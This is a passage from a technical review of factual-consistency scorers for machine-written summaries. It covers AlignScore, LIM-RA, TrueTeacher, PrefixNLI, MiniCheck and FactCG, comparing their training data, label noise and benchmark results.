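The SummaC version of the Polytope dataset counts a summary as inconsistent if it leaves out a key point or includes an irrelevant one. Zha and colleagues relabelled the dataset because neither fault makes a summary unsupported. This is reasonable, but it means that their Polytope figures aren't comparable with earlier ones.

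The AlignScore team also cleaned the test data. Some of the older summaries were entirely in lower case or had codes in place of brackets, and the team restored the normal text, using the article as a guide to capital letters. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, reran AlignScore without this cleaning on five of the SummaC sets. Its average AUC was 82.9, while the original figures for the same sets average 87.8. QAFactEval, an older scorer that generates questions from a summary and checks the answers against the article, also averaged 82.9 in their comparison, so AlignScore's lead on these sets depended on the cleaning. Language models now usually write with normal capitals and punctuation, so the higher figure may be the better guide for current use, but the drop shows that the scorer is sensitive to changes that don't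 affect meaning.

### How unfamiliar were the test sets?

Zha and colleagues say that 19 of their 22 test datasets never appeared in the training data. This count includes repeats, such as the XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues, which appear in SummaC, in TRUE and in a third group of tests. Counting each dataset once leaves twelve that are new to the model. Of these, eight contain summaries of CNN/Daily Mail or XSum articles, three contain dialogue replies and one contains summaries of chat conversations.

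For the CNN/Daily Mail sets, "unseen" means that the summaries and their labels were new, but the model had trained on the same kind of article in DocNLI. Copied text doesn't seem to explain the results. Zha and colleagues searched ALIGN's training data for sequences of 8 to 13 words that also appear in the tests. At most 9.3% of the examples in any news-summary set had a match, and removing them barely changed the scores. However, this check can't detect similarities in subject or style.

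Grouping TRUE's datasets by type tests generality better. The table gives the average AUC for each type, calculated from Zha and colleagues' results on individual datasets. SummaC-ZS is the version of Laban and colleagues' scorer with no trained layer.

| Scorer | Five news-summary sets | Three dialogue sets | Three sets in AlignScore's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 84.8 | 82.1 | 97.2 |
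| QAFactEval | 79.3 | 79.5 | 81.9 |
| SummaC-ZS | 74.8 | 84.0 | 93.0 |
| FactCC | 66.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |

AlignScore lost little accuracy on dialogue, whereas FactCC fell to near chance. But AlignScore went from 10 points ahead of SummaC-ZS on news summaries to 2 points behind it on dialogue, and at least one older scorer beat it on each of the three dialogue sets. Zha and colleagues cite one of these sets, DialFact, as evidence that AlignScore generalises to new data. AlignScore's AUC on DialFact was 85.1, compared with 87.1 for SummaC-ZS.

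On the chat summaries, however, AlignScore's correlation with human judgements was 0.45, compared with 0.39 for QAFactEval and 0.14 for SummaC-ZS. Its advantage may therefore depend more on the text being a summary than on the subject being news.

Wang and colleagues provide more evidence on how subject matter affects the scorers with SummEdits, a benchmark of summaries from ten domains. AlignScore averaged 80.6 and QAFactEval 69.4, so the variety in AlignScore's training data probably did help. But scores ranged from 91.5 on earnings calls to 61.6 on legislative bills. GPT-3.5 generated the inconsistent summaries, and the errors it makes when told to may differ from those a summariser makes by accident. *MiniCheck* excludes SummEdits from its tests for this reason.

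### Which training data helped

To find out which tasks mattered, Zha and colleagues retrained the smaller version several times, leaving out one task each time. Removing question answering hurt performance the most, followed by removing fact verification. Question answering makes up only about a tenth of the examples, so quantity doesn't explain its value. Its passages are fairly long, averaging 119 words in SQuAD v2 and 273 in RACE, and its wrong answers usually fit the sentence believably. In both respects, these examples resemble the summarisation tests more than pairs of photo captions do.

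Removing the NLI data improved results on most of the benchmarks, even though it was the largest part of the training set and factual-consistency scoring grew out of NLI. Zha and colleagues suggest that NLI texts are too short and that the other tasks have larger and better datasets. Short texts can't be the whole explanation, because the NLI data includes DocNLI, whose contexts average 285 words. DocNLI's crude artificial errors may have caused some of the harm. The experiment removed all four NLI datasets together, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

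Zha and colleagues tried the reverse with ALIGN, adding tasks step by step to a model trained only on NLI. The next step added fact verification and paraphrases, and the average AUC on SummaC fell from 78.1 to 74.9. They suspect the drop came from the paraphrase data, where only texts with exactly the same information count as a match. The average on TRUE rose from 77.5 to 80.3, but TRUE includes three datasets of the types they had just added. Later steps improved both averages, and the last one, question answering, brought them to 85.9 on SummaC and 85.3 on TRUE.

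The evidence on synthetic data is mixed. Zha and colleagues found that it helped AlignScore, but they warn that their rules could produce noisy examples that don't match the types or frequencies of real systems' errors. Removing the synthetic data from ALIGN's training raised its average on general language-understanding tasks from 82.5 to 82.9.

More data of a similar kind made little difference. ALIGN was trained on 5.9 million examples from 28 datasets, and its larger version averaged 89.0 on SummaC and 87.2 on TRUE, almost the same as AlignScore.

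### LIM-RA: a tenth of the data, cleaned

Wang and colleagues asked whether AlignScore needed all 4.7 million examples. They inspected the training data and found several faults:

- The statements made from questions and answers were often badly written. Simply placing the answer after the question worked better.
- Many of the invented wrong answers were the same as the right answer or very close to it, so supported claims carried the label "not aligned". They filtered these out with a model that measures similarity.
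- Some contexts were too long for the model, which could cut off the sentence that supported the claim. They kept only contexts under 512 tokens.
- Four datasets, including MS MARCO and WikiHow, brought no improvement, so they dropped them.

They then took 20,000 examples from each remaining dataset, 452,000 in total. Their final scorer, LIM-RA, also uses a newer base model, DeBERTa, and extra training data described below. Its average score was higher than AlignScore's on all four benchmarks they used. The table shows the effects of the data and the base model separately, measured by average AUC on SummaC, TRUE and SummEdits.

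| Base model | Further training | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with NLI training | None | 71.6 |
| RoBERTa | 4.7 million examples (AlignScore) | 83.2 |
| RoBERTa | 452,000 cleaned examples | 84.1 |
| DeBERTa with NLI training | None | 82.1 |
| DeBERTa with NLI training | 452,000 cleaned examples | 86.0 |
| DeBERTa with NLI training | The same, plus edited names and numbers (LIM-RA) | 86.4 |

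With RoBERTa as the base model, the cleaned tenth scored 0.9 points higher than the full set, so most of the 4.7 million examples were unnecessary. The recast data still helped, since a RoBERTa model trained only on NLI scored more than 11 points below AlignScore. But a DeBERTa model trained only on NLI came within about a point of AlignScore, so the base model mattered about as much as the dataset.

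Wang and colleagues found that performance peaked at 452,000 training examples for DeBERTa and 1.6 million for RoBERTa, and fell when they added more. They compared these amounts on the same benchmarks they report results on, so the amounts they chose may look slightly better than they are.

They also found that AlignScore handled small changes to names and numbers badly:

| Change to a correct claim | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | LIM-RA after |
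|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie Louise" becomes "Mari Louze" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "2,000 ft" becomes "2000 ft" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The second result is plainly wrong, because removing a comma doesn't change the number. The first is more debatable. Wang and colleagues treat the misspelt name as an error the scorer should catch, but an annotator might take it for a typo and accept the claim.

Cleaning the data didn't solve the problem with names. On a test set of altered names, AlignScore had an AUC of 64.3, and the scorer trained only on cleaned data had 64.0. LIM-RA reached 84.8 after also training on about 20,000 examples with names that a language model had altered in the same way, and about as many with changed or reworded numbers. Here again, the scorer was trained and tested on the same type of artificial error. The added examples raised the average on the three general benchmarks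 by only 0.4 points.

### AlignScore at a fixed threshold

AUC doesn't measure how well AlignScore performs at a threshold chosen in advance. *MiniCheck*, which also trained AlignScore further on machine-written pairs, tested the original model at a threshold of 0.5 on human-labelled summaries from relatively recent summarisers. AlignScore's balanced accuracy was 71.4% on XSum summaries but 52.4% on CNN/Daily Mail summaries (the AggreFact-CNN test set), barely above the 50% expected by chance.

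The 52.4% isn't directly comparable with the AUC of 88.6 on SummaC, because a scorer can rank summaries well and still accept nearly all of them at a threshold of 0.5. The summaries also differ. AggreFact-CNN leaves out the output of the oldest summarisers, whose mistakes Tang and colleagues found easier to detect. It also has only about 56 unsupported summaries out of 558, so catching or missing one changes the balanced accuracy by nearly a point.

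Tuning the threshold on similar labelled summaries raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy on AggreFact-CNN to 62.6%, so the fixed threshold accounts for about 10 points of the poor result. Zha and colleagues had also tuned thresholds when they measured balanced accuracy on SummaC, where AlignScore averaged 82.0%. Since the measure is the same, the remaining gap of almost 20 points must come mainly from the test data, including the text cleaning.

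Averaging over sentences probably also contributed. The summaries in AggreFact-CNN average 58 words, long enough for several sentences, so one unsupported sentence may not pull the average score below 0.5. In another experiment, *MiniCheck* split each summary into separate facts and accepted it only if AlignScore accepted every one. Balanced accuracy on AggreFact-CNN rose from 52.4% to 65.6% without tuning. On the XSum summaries, which are usually a single sentence, the same change lowered it from 71.4% to 68.3%.

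## TrueTeacher: real summaries labelled by a larger model

Hardly any of the unsupported claims in AlignScore's training data were mistakes a summariser made on its own. Gekhman and colleagues at Google Research built TrueTeacher, a dataset and scorer, by collecting such mistakes directly and labelling them with a much larger language model, the *teacher*. A smaller model, the *student*, learns from these labels.

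### From article to label

Gekhman and colleagues first trained five sizes of T5, a Google language model, to write summaries in the style of XSum. Each of the five then summarised the same CNN/Daily Mail articles. The teacher, FLAN-PaLM, has 540 billion parameters. It received each article with each summary and answered "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the summary could be inferred from the article. This produced about 1.38 million labelled pairs:

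| Summariser | Labelled supported | Labelled unsupported | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 88,129 | 190,012 | 68% |
| T5-base | 161,177 | 118,480 | 42% |
| T5-large | 195,681 | 81,986 | 30% |
| T5-3B | 229,097 | 45,662 | 17% |
| T5-11B | 233,815 | 39,423 | 14% |

One article reports that crews in Los Angeles spent hours pulling a fire truck out of a sinkhole in an area that had already flooded. A summariser wrote that a single firefighter rescued the truck and that the truck's sinking caused the flood. FactCC couldn't produce this error by swapping names and negating sentences.

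The summarisers train on XSum's unreliable reference summaries, so they probably add more unsupported claims, which gives the teacher more errors to label. The student never trains on those reference summaries.

Most of T5-small's summaries are unsupported and few of T5-11B's are, so a student model could gain accuracy by recognising the smaller model's style, without comparing the summary with the article. Gekhman and colleagues don't report testing for this.

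### How good the labels are

Ten researchers with experience of the task checked the teacher's labels on 100 pairs and agreed with 89 of them. They agreed with 49 of the 50 "unsupported" labels but only 40 of the 50 "supported" ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that the teacher's usual mistake is to label an unsupported summary as supported.

Gekhman and colleagues tried to remove these mistakes by asking the teacher whether it was sure of each "supported" label. This filtering discarded 15% of the dataset and, by their estimate, made the labels about 5% more accurate. It didn't improve the student, whose average AUC was 86.0 with filtering and 86.4 without it.

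### Results on news summaries

The main student, the 11-billion-parameter T5, was trained on equal numbers of supported and unsupported pairs, together with ANLI, a human-labelled NLI dataset designed to be hard for models. Its average AUC on the five news-summary sets in *TRUE* was 87.8, compared with 84.9 for the teacher and 82.7 for the same model trained on ANLI alone. The student scored higher than the teacher on all five sets, although it is about fifty times smaller. AlignScore, which uses a model about thirty times smaller than the student, averaged 84.8 on these sets.

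Gekhman and colleagues used some human labels, from sentences that Kryściński and colleagues had annotated, to choose the teacher's prompt and to decide which version of the student to keep.

The TrueTeacher paper also compares its dataset with four earlier synthetic ones. Three are described above. The fourth, FactEdit, blanks out phrases in reference summaries and fills the gaps with a model's lower-ranked guesses. Each dataset supplied 100,000 examples based on CNN/Daily Mail articles, and the same T5 model was trained on each. The figures are average AUCs on human-labelled summaries.

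| Synthetic data | CNN/Daily Mail, synthetic only | XSum, synthetic only | CNN/Daily Mail, with ANLI | XSum, with ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactEdit | 80.7 | 66.2 | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| DocNLI | 81.7 | 81.1 | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| FactCC | 81.2 | 65.1 | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 69.7 | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 85.7 | 87.9 | 86.0 |

Falsesum was as good as TrueTeacher on summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, but only TrueTeacher avoided a drop in performance on XSum. TrueTeacher's summarisers had trained on XSum, an advantage the other four datasets lacked. The XSum articles were new to the student, but the style of the summaries and probably many of the errors were not. Gekhman and colleagues are therefore only partly right to call the XSum sets out-of-domain and to credit the result to the variety of model-written summaries.

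Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested TrueTeacher's data more broadly in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*. They trained the same size of T5 on it and measured an average AUC of 88.06 on all eleven *TRUE* datasets, which include dialogue and fact verification. Training on their own synthetic data, which language models wrote to cover 38 kinds of text, gave 85.75. So the benefit of TrueTeacher's data isn't confined to news summaries, though the paper doesn't give TrueTeacher's results on the individual datasets.

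Do the realistic errors or the better labels deserve the credit? Gekhman and colleagues tested this with two hybrids, again adding ANLI:

| Summaries | Labels | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Falsesum | Falsesum | 80.8 |
| Falsesum | Teacher | 85.3 |
| TrueTeacher | Teacher, with extra labels flipped at random | 85.5 |
| TrueTeacher | Teacher | 86.4 |

TrueTeacher flipped enough of its labels to lower their accuracy from 89% to Falsesum's estimated 83.5%, and concluded that summaries and labels matter about equally. But the flips were random, while Falsesum's wrong labels occur in particular situations, such as when the model fills a gap with an equivalent phrase. The third row therefore probably understates the harm from labels of Falsesum's quality.

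### Why random mistakes average out and systematic ones don't

A student model can outperform the source of its labels. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Who Said What* with images of handwritten digits. When they replaced half of the training labels with random wrong digits, the trained network misread only 2.29% of new images, compared with 1.01% when every label was right. With 80% of the labels wrong, it misread 8.23%. Even then, the right digit was the most common label for images of each digit, appearing 20% of the time, compared with about 9% for each wrong digit.

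*LLMaAA* (2023), a study of small models trained on language models' labels, gives a simple argument for the case of two labels. Suppose the teacher labels a certain kind of claim correctly with probability *p*, and the student can't predict where the mistakes fall. If the student gives the correct label a probability *s*, its average cross-entropy loss is

−*p* log *s* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *s*),

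which is lowest when *s* = *p*. If *p* is above 0.5, the student therefore favours the correct label every time, while the teacher is right only a fraction *p* of the time. The teacher doesn't have to answer at random for this to work. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text can still make scattered mistakes across similar texts.

Suppose the teacher labels 100 unsupported claims about what people said about the Mill Lane library. The student then scores similar claims, with a threshold of 0.5. These numbers are invented:

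| Claims the teacher wrongly accepts | Teacher's accuracy | Student's scores | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, with no pattern | 80% | About 0.2 for every claim | 100% |
| 20, exactly those that name the wrong speaker | 80% | Near 1 for wrong speakers, near 0 for the rest | 80% |
| 60, with no pattern | 40% | About 0.6 for every claim | 0% |

In the second case, the teacher's mistakes share a pattern that the student can learn, such as accepting claims that attribute Helen Marsh's words to the council. Accepting these claims lowers the student's training loss, so more labels from the same teacher only reinforce the mistake. A test set whose reference labels contain the same mistake would not reveal it. In the third case, which is worse, the teacher is wrong more often than right about a kind of claim, and averaging makes the student wrong about it every time. *Deep Learning is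 Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found a similar limit with images, where networks tolerated even patterned errors as long as the correct label stayed slightly more common than any other.

Experiments on text show the same contrast. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) gave random wrong labels to 70% of English news items, and BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10%. On Hausa news, where simple rules had mislabelled about half of the items, accuracy fell by up to 35%. One such rule labelled a text "Africa" if it named an African country or capital, and a model can easily learn to copy this rule. The Hausa set had only about 2,000 training items, compared with 108,000 in English, which may explain part of the difference.

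In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) proved for one family of statistical models that a student imitating a teacher with a fixed bias cannot get its error below a certain level, however much data it gets. They propose using the teacher to estimate the student's errors instead of supplying its answers. This removes much of the bias but requires some examples with real labels, which are scarce in this field.

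Language models' mistakes seem to be a mixture of both kinds. *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (Zhao, 2023) trained a 220-million-parameter model on sentence structures labelled by a 175-billion-parameter one. On one dataset, the student scored 77.2 and the teacher 74.5. The student also learned the more accurate labels faster, so at least some of the teacher's mistakes must have been hard to imitate.

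The same is probably true of TrueTeacher, though Gekhman and colleagues offer other explanations for the student's lead over the teacher, namely that it specialises in one task and trained on the right kind of text. ANLI also contributed to the lead, since a student trained on 100,000 TrueTeacher examples without ANLI had an average AUC of 85.2, about level with the teacher's 84.9.

The student could inherit the teacher's tendency to accept unsupported summaries. AUC might not reveal this, because unsupported summaries could score lower than supported ones and still pass the threshold.

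### Other languages and newer summaries

Because the teacher model is multilingual, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the procedure with how-to articles in English, French, Spanish and German. They tested a multilingual student model on 3,150 human-rated news summaries in 45 languages. Its AUC was 71.6 with NLI data alone, 73.8 after adding 100,000 English examples, and 75.3 when the same number of examples was spread over the four languages. This last version scored higher than the NLI-only version in 35 of the 45 languages, most of which had no examples in the new data. Hindi rose from 72.2 to 86.5, while Russian fell from 88.8 to 81.2. The figures for individual languages are rough because each is based on only 70 summaries.

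TrueTeacher's 11-billion-parameter student model transferred much worse to summaries from newer language models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared it with GPT-4o prompted to do the same task. The figures are balanced accuracies on whole summaries.

| Test set | Summaries written by | TrueTeacher | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
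| AggreFact | T5, BART and a similar model | 77.6 | 81.6 |
| RAGTruth | GPT-4, Llama 2 and others | 61.6 | 82.6 |
| TofuEval | GPT-3.5 and others | 57.4 | 76.3 |

GPT-4o did about as well on RAGTruth as on the older summaries, so the newer ones aren't simply harder to judge. Error shift is a likely cause, since every unsupported summary in TrueTeacher's data came from a T5 model. Summary length doesn't explain much of the drop, since TrueTeacher still scored only 56.5 on RAGTruth and 58.5 on TofuEval when Tamber and colleagues split the summaries into separate claims. They don't report AUC, so a badly placed threshold can't be ruled out as a cause of some of the drop.

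*FaithBench* (2024) introduced a fourth set, on which TrueTeacher's balanced accuracy was 54.2%. This result is weaker evidence of how TrueTeacher performs on typical summaries, because *FaithBench* selected articles on which several scorers, including TrueTeacher, had disagreed.

### PrefixNLI: finding where the error starts

TrueTeacher gives each summary a single label, which doesn't show which words are wrong. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) needed that information to check a summary while a model is still writing it. They count an unfinished text as supported if some sensible ending would make the whole text supported.

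MiniTrue is a model of about one billion parameters, trained on TrueTeacher's data and ANLI. Its average AUC on the five news-summary sets was 85.3, slightly above the 540-billion-parameter teacher's. It was then trained further on two sets of unfinished summaries.

For the first set, GPT-4 marked the first unsupported phrase in each summary that TrueTeacher labels unsupported. If a summary reads "The library reopened on 4 May with a new children's room" and GPT-4 marks "with a new children's room", then "The library reopened on 4 May" becomes a supported example and the full sentence an unsupported one. Harary and colleagues left out texts that stop partway through the marked phrase, because their label is unclear. This method uses TrueTeacher's "unsupported" labels, which are more reliable than its "supported" ones, but GPT-4's choice of phrase adds another unverified step.

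The second set was based on the errors the model still missed. An OpenAI model wrote new summaries, each with one deliberate, subtle error: a plausible but unstated inference, a changed detail such as a date, an unsupported emotional interpretation, or several facts merged into a false generalisation.

Harary and colleagues measured F1 for unsupported text. F1 is high only if the model catches most errors and raises few false alarms. They tested the model on unfinished versions of human-labelled summaries from SummEdits and RAGTruth.

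| Training | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| MiniTrue (complete summaries only) | 69.8 | 27.5 |
| Plus error positions from GPT-4 | 77.5 | 44.7 |
| Plus deliberately written errors | 78.1 | 47.6 |

The error positions brought most of the improvement, 7.7 and 17.2 points, although some of it may come just from training on unfinished text. The written errors added 0.6 points on SummEdits, which is within the margin of error, and 2.9 on RAGTruth. Harary and colleagues chose the error types after studying mistakes on a development portion of RAGTruth, so the larger gain there may not carry over to other text.

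They then used the finished model to steer summarisers, lowering the probability of any word that would probably leave the text unsupported. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of sentences that a MiniCheck model judged to be supported rose from 76.2% to 82.4% on XSum articles and from 80.1% to 85.8% on CNN/Daily Mail. Ratings by GPT-4.1 also improved.

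## MiniCheck and its successors: training pairs written by a language model

TrueTeacher needed a stock of articles to summarise before its teacher could label anything. No such stock exists for many of the claims people now want to check, such as a chatbot's answers to specialists' questions, because a specialist has to write each question first. *MiniCheck* therefore used GPT-4 to write the training pairs. The pairs were meant to teach two skills that the paper had found weak in older scorers: checking every fact in a claim, and combining evidence from several sentences of the context. There were 14,000 pairs, half from each of two procedures.

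### From a claim to a document

The first procedure starts from about 400 claims in Wikipedia. Suppose one of them is "The Mill Lane library reopened on 4 May after a £2.1 million repair". GPT-3.5 splits it into two facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that should support it only together:

| Fact | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The library reopened on 4 May | The builders handed back the keys on 1 May. | The library opened its doors three days later. |
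| The repair cost £2.1 million | The council had set aside £1.9 million for the repair. | The final bill was £200,000 over budget. |

GPT-4 then writes a short news article that includes all four sentences but draws no conclusions from them. The article supports the claim, although it states neither the date of the reopening nor the total cost. For an unsupported pair, GPT-4 writes a new article from only three of the sentences. If the new article leaves out the overspend, a reader knows the budget but can't work out the total cost. In a real example from the data, the claim gives a stadium's capacity as 3,000, and the article says that the stadium held 1,500 people before a renovation doubled the seating.

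Each fact also serves as a claim of its own, which gives pairs like these:

| Article | Whole claim | Date only | Cost only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| No "three days later" | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |
| No "£200,000 over budget" | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

The same claim thus appears with both labels, so a scorer has to use the article. In FactCC's data, a classifier could spot most of the unsupported claims without it. The length of a claim still gives some clue to its label, because with one full article and four shortened ones, the whole claim is unsupported in four cases out of five, and each single fact, which is shorter, in only two. *MiniCheck* doesn't report how well a classifier would do from the claims alone.

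Each example's label follows from how the example is built, and GPT-4 checks the steps. It confirms that each pair of sentences supports its fact, that the article contains every sentence, and that the fact no longer follows once a sentence is missing. For the last check, GPT-4 is given only the remaining sentence and the claim's other facts, because it makes fewer mistakes on short texts. This check removed 53% of the articles meant to be unsupported. So the missing sentence was unnecessary in roughly half of the cases, and some of the *supported* articles probably require less combining of evidence than intended.

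### From a document to a claim

The second procedure adds documents written by people to the scorer's training data. The team collected about 300 news articles of roughly 500 words, cut each into three parts, and had GPT-4 summarise each part in one sentence of at most 15 words. They assumed these summaries were correct.

Suppose one part of an article gives the library's reopening date in one sentence and the cost in another, and GPT-4 summarises that part as the same claim. A program deletes one sentence at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 judges whether the remaining text supports each of the two facts. If the cost sentence is deleted, GPT-4 should find the date supported but not the cost, which makes the whole claim unsupported. If the remaining text also gives the cost, the claim stays supported. GPT-4 also compares the claim with the other two parts of the article, because news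 reports often repeat information in different words.

Here the labels are teacher labels from GPT-4, like TrueTeacher's, but GPT-4 judges one short fact at a time and a program combines the judgments.

The assumption about the summaries may not always hold. In one example summary in *MiniCheck*, delays have dashed hopes for the 2024 box office, "costing potentially $500 million", but in the article that figure is a loss for 2023. A lenient reader would accept the sentence because the delays did cost that much, but a strict reader might not.

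### Missing support and noisy labels

Three of the researchers labelled 40 pairs from each procedure without seeing the existing labels, then settled their disagreements. The existing labels matched the agreed ones in 80% of the pairs from the first procedure and 78% from the second. The researchers' individual labels matched in 85% and 88%, but they had an advantage because they had helped to set the agreed labels. With only 40 pairs per procedure, the true figures could easily be ten points higher or lower. The estimated accuracy of the existing labels is close to that of Falsesum's and below that of TrueTeacher's, so cleaner labels don't explain MiniCheck's success.

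For many of the disputed pairs, the disagreement was over how much a reader may infer from the passage. In one pair, the claim is that a woman lived with a man in the village of Spean Bridge and later married him there, but the passage mentions the couple living in the village only after the wedding.

Both procedures work by leaving sentences out, so nearly all of the unsupported pairs lack evidence and few contain a contradiction. An omission can still create an apparent contradiction. For example, an article that mentions only the £1.9 million budget seems to conflict with a claim that the bill was £2.1 million, although a bill can differ from the budget.

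This suits LLM-AggreFact, the collection of human-labelled datasets the team tested the scorers on, because contradictions are rare there. On text with many contradictions, the scorers would have to rely more on their other training data. For two of the three MiniCheck models, this was 21,000 examples from ANLI, the human-written NLI dataset that TrueTeacher also used.

### Results at a fixed threshold

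MiniCheck-FT5 starts from Flan-T5, a version of T5, and MiniCheck-DBTA from DeBERTa. MiniCheck-RBTA starts from AlignScore and is trained further on only the 14,000 synthetic pairs. All three models were trained on the pairs with real articles last, which worked better than mixing all the training data. The figures are average balanced accuracies on ten datasets.

| Scorer | Parameters | Training examples | Threshold fixed at the midpoint | Threshold tuned for each dataset |
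|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 355 million | 14,000 more | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 355 million | 35,000 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4 (early 2024) | Not public | – | 75.3 | – |

MiniCheck-FT5 nearly matched GPT-4, and checking the 13,000 test claims with it cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 of early 2024 is now an old model, but the result showed that a scorer with fewer than a billion parameters could perform about as well as the large models of its time.

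Further training on the 14,000 synthetic pairs turned AlignScore into MiniCheck-RBTA and raised its score from 70.4 to 72.7, or to 73.1 if one averages the ten published dataset scores. The pairs amount to 0.3% of the 4.7 million examples AlignScore was originally trained on. Because MiniCheck-RBTA was trained on both sets, the gain doesn't show that 14,000 good examples can replace the 4.7 million.

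MiniCheck-FT5's lead over AlignScore is also uneven. It is less than one point on four of the ten datasets but 17.5 points on AggreFact-CNN. That dataset accounts for 40% of the average lead, although it has very few unsupported summaries. Tuning the thresholds shrinks the average lead from 4.3 points to 2.9.

Thresholds also explain much of MiniCheck-FT5's gain from the synthetic pairs. At a threshold of 0.5, the same model trained on the ANLI examples alone averaged 59.9, which is 14.8 points lower. With a tuned threshold, the ANLI-only model reached 69.1, and the difference fell to 6.0. More than half of the benefit therefore came from moving scores for document-length text to the right side of 0.5, which is useful but isn't evidence of better reasoning. Either half of the synthetic data brought most of the gain by itself, with an average of 71.5 using only the pairs from the first procedure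 and 72.7 using only those from the second.

Some results suggest that MiniCheck-FT5 learned to check every fact in a claim. Splitting claims into separate facts raised AlignScore's average by 1.1 points, lowered MiniCheck-FT5's by 1.4, and barely changed GPT-4's. It also takes two to four times as much computation.

To test whether the elaborate procedures were necessary, the team also trained models on simpler pairs, which they made by asking GPT-4 directly for supporting articles and altered versions of them, or for summaries with errors inserted. These models did badly on held-out examples from the full procedures, and one did worse than guessing. But those examples were built the same way as MiniCheck's own training data, and the comparison doesn't include human-labelled claims, so it doesn't show how much the extra steps help on real text.

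### FactCG: claims that connect several facts

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, asked whether MiniCheck's claims were as complex as real ones. They had GPT-4o turn each document into a graph of people, places and things, linked by their stated relations. They then counted the connected links, or *hops*, that each claim relies on. In MiniCheck's pairs made from real articles, 71% of the supported claims needed only one hop. Among supported sentences that language models wrote for RAGTruth, a human-labelled dataset, the share was 43% for summaries and for descriptions of structured data, and 51% for answers to questions.

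The gap is partly due to length, because one of MiniCheck's procedures splits summaries of at most 15 words into even shorter claims. A hop also differs from what the other procedure trains a scorer to handle. Working out the library's final bill requires reading two sentences, but the claim states only one relation, between the repair and its cost.

Lei and colleagues made longer chains in two ways. They converted questions and answers from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions require several facts, into 14,646 claims. They also took the news texts from MiniCheck's data and picked chains of three or four links from their graphs. An article about the library might say that Helen Marsh manages it, that a firm called Carter repaired it and that Carter is based in Leeds. GPT-4o then wrote a claim that covered the chain, such as "A Leeds firm repaired the library that Helen Marsh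 manages". For the unsupported version, it rewrote the article without one of the links, such as the one between Carter and Leeds. The second method produced 2,068 pairs.

No model judges whether the article supports the claim, so Lei and colleagues argue that their scorer can surpass GPT-4o. TrueTeacher weakens this argument, because its student model outperformed the teacher that had labelled all of its training data. Deleting links from the graph without checking that the support is gone is also risky. More than half of MiniCheck's attempts to remove support failed, although those attempts deleted sentences written by GPT-4 rather than graph links.

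They added the new pairs to MiniCheck's training data and trained the same three base models. The figures are balanced accuracies averaged over the ten datasets above and RAGTruth.

| Base model | MiniCheck, tuned | FactCG, tuned | MiniCheck, fixed | FactCG, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (AlignScore) | 74.4 | 75.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 |
| DeBERTa | 74.1 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 75.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

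With tuned thresholds, all three models improved, and the DeBERTa version scored higher than GPT-4o's 75.9. At a fixed threshold, only the DeBERTa version improved, and it stayed just below GPT-4o. GPT-4o answers yes or no, so it had no threshold to tune.

Even the DeBERTa result may not be due to the data alone, because Lei and colleagues also changed the model's input format, wrapping the document and claim in a written question. Removing either set of new pairs lowered its score by at most 0.5 points, while removing both lowered it by 3.1. But the scores for "both removed" match those of the original MiniCheck model on every dataset, so the 3.1-point drop probably includes the effect of the format change.

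A second test measured the intended skill more directly. Lei and colleagues took supported claims from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims for which annotators had marked the sentences needed as evidence. They kept claims that needed at least two sentences and deleted enough of the evidence to leave every marked set incomplete. A good scorer should accept the claim before the deletion and reject it afterwards. The first column of the table below can be derived from the other two.

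| Scorer | Accepts the claim with the full document | Share of those it then rejects | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 76% | 18% | 14% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 71% | 34% | 24% |
| FactCG, RoBERTa | 45% | 54% | 24% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 70% | 38% | 27% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 76% | 45% | 34% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 78% | 37% | 29% |
| FactCG, Flan-T5 | 71% | 46% | 32% |

MiniCheck's training pairs consist largely of such deletions, and its RoBERTa version caught almost twice as many of them as AlignScore, the model it started from. Yet after a marked sentence was removed, all three MiniCheck models still accepted more than 60% of the claims they had accepted before. FactCG did better with DeBERTa and Flan-T5, but with RoBERTa it only became stricter, rejecting more than half of the claims even when the evidence was complete.

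### ClearCheck: multi-hop claims with worked reasoning

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested MiniCheck-7B, a later and larger version built on InternLM2.5. They describe its training data as 14,000 ANLI examples and 21,000 synthetic ones written by Llama 3.1 405B. The earlier MiniCheck models used the opposite proportions, so the two numbers may be swapped.

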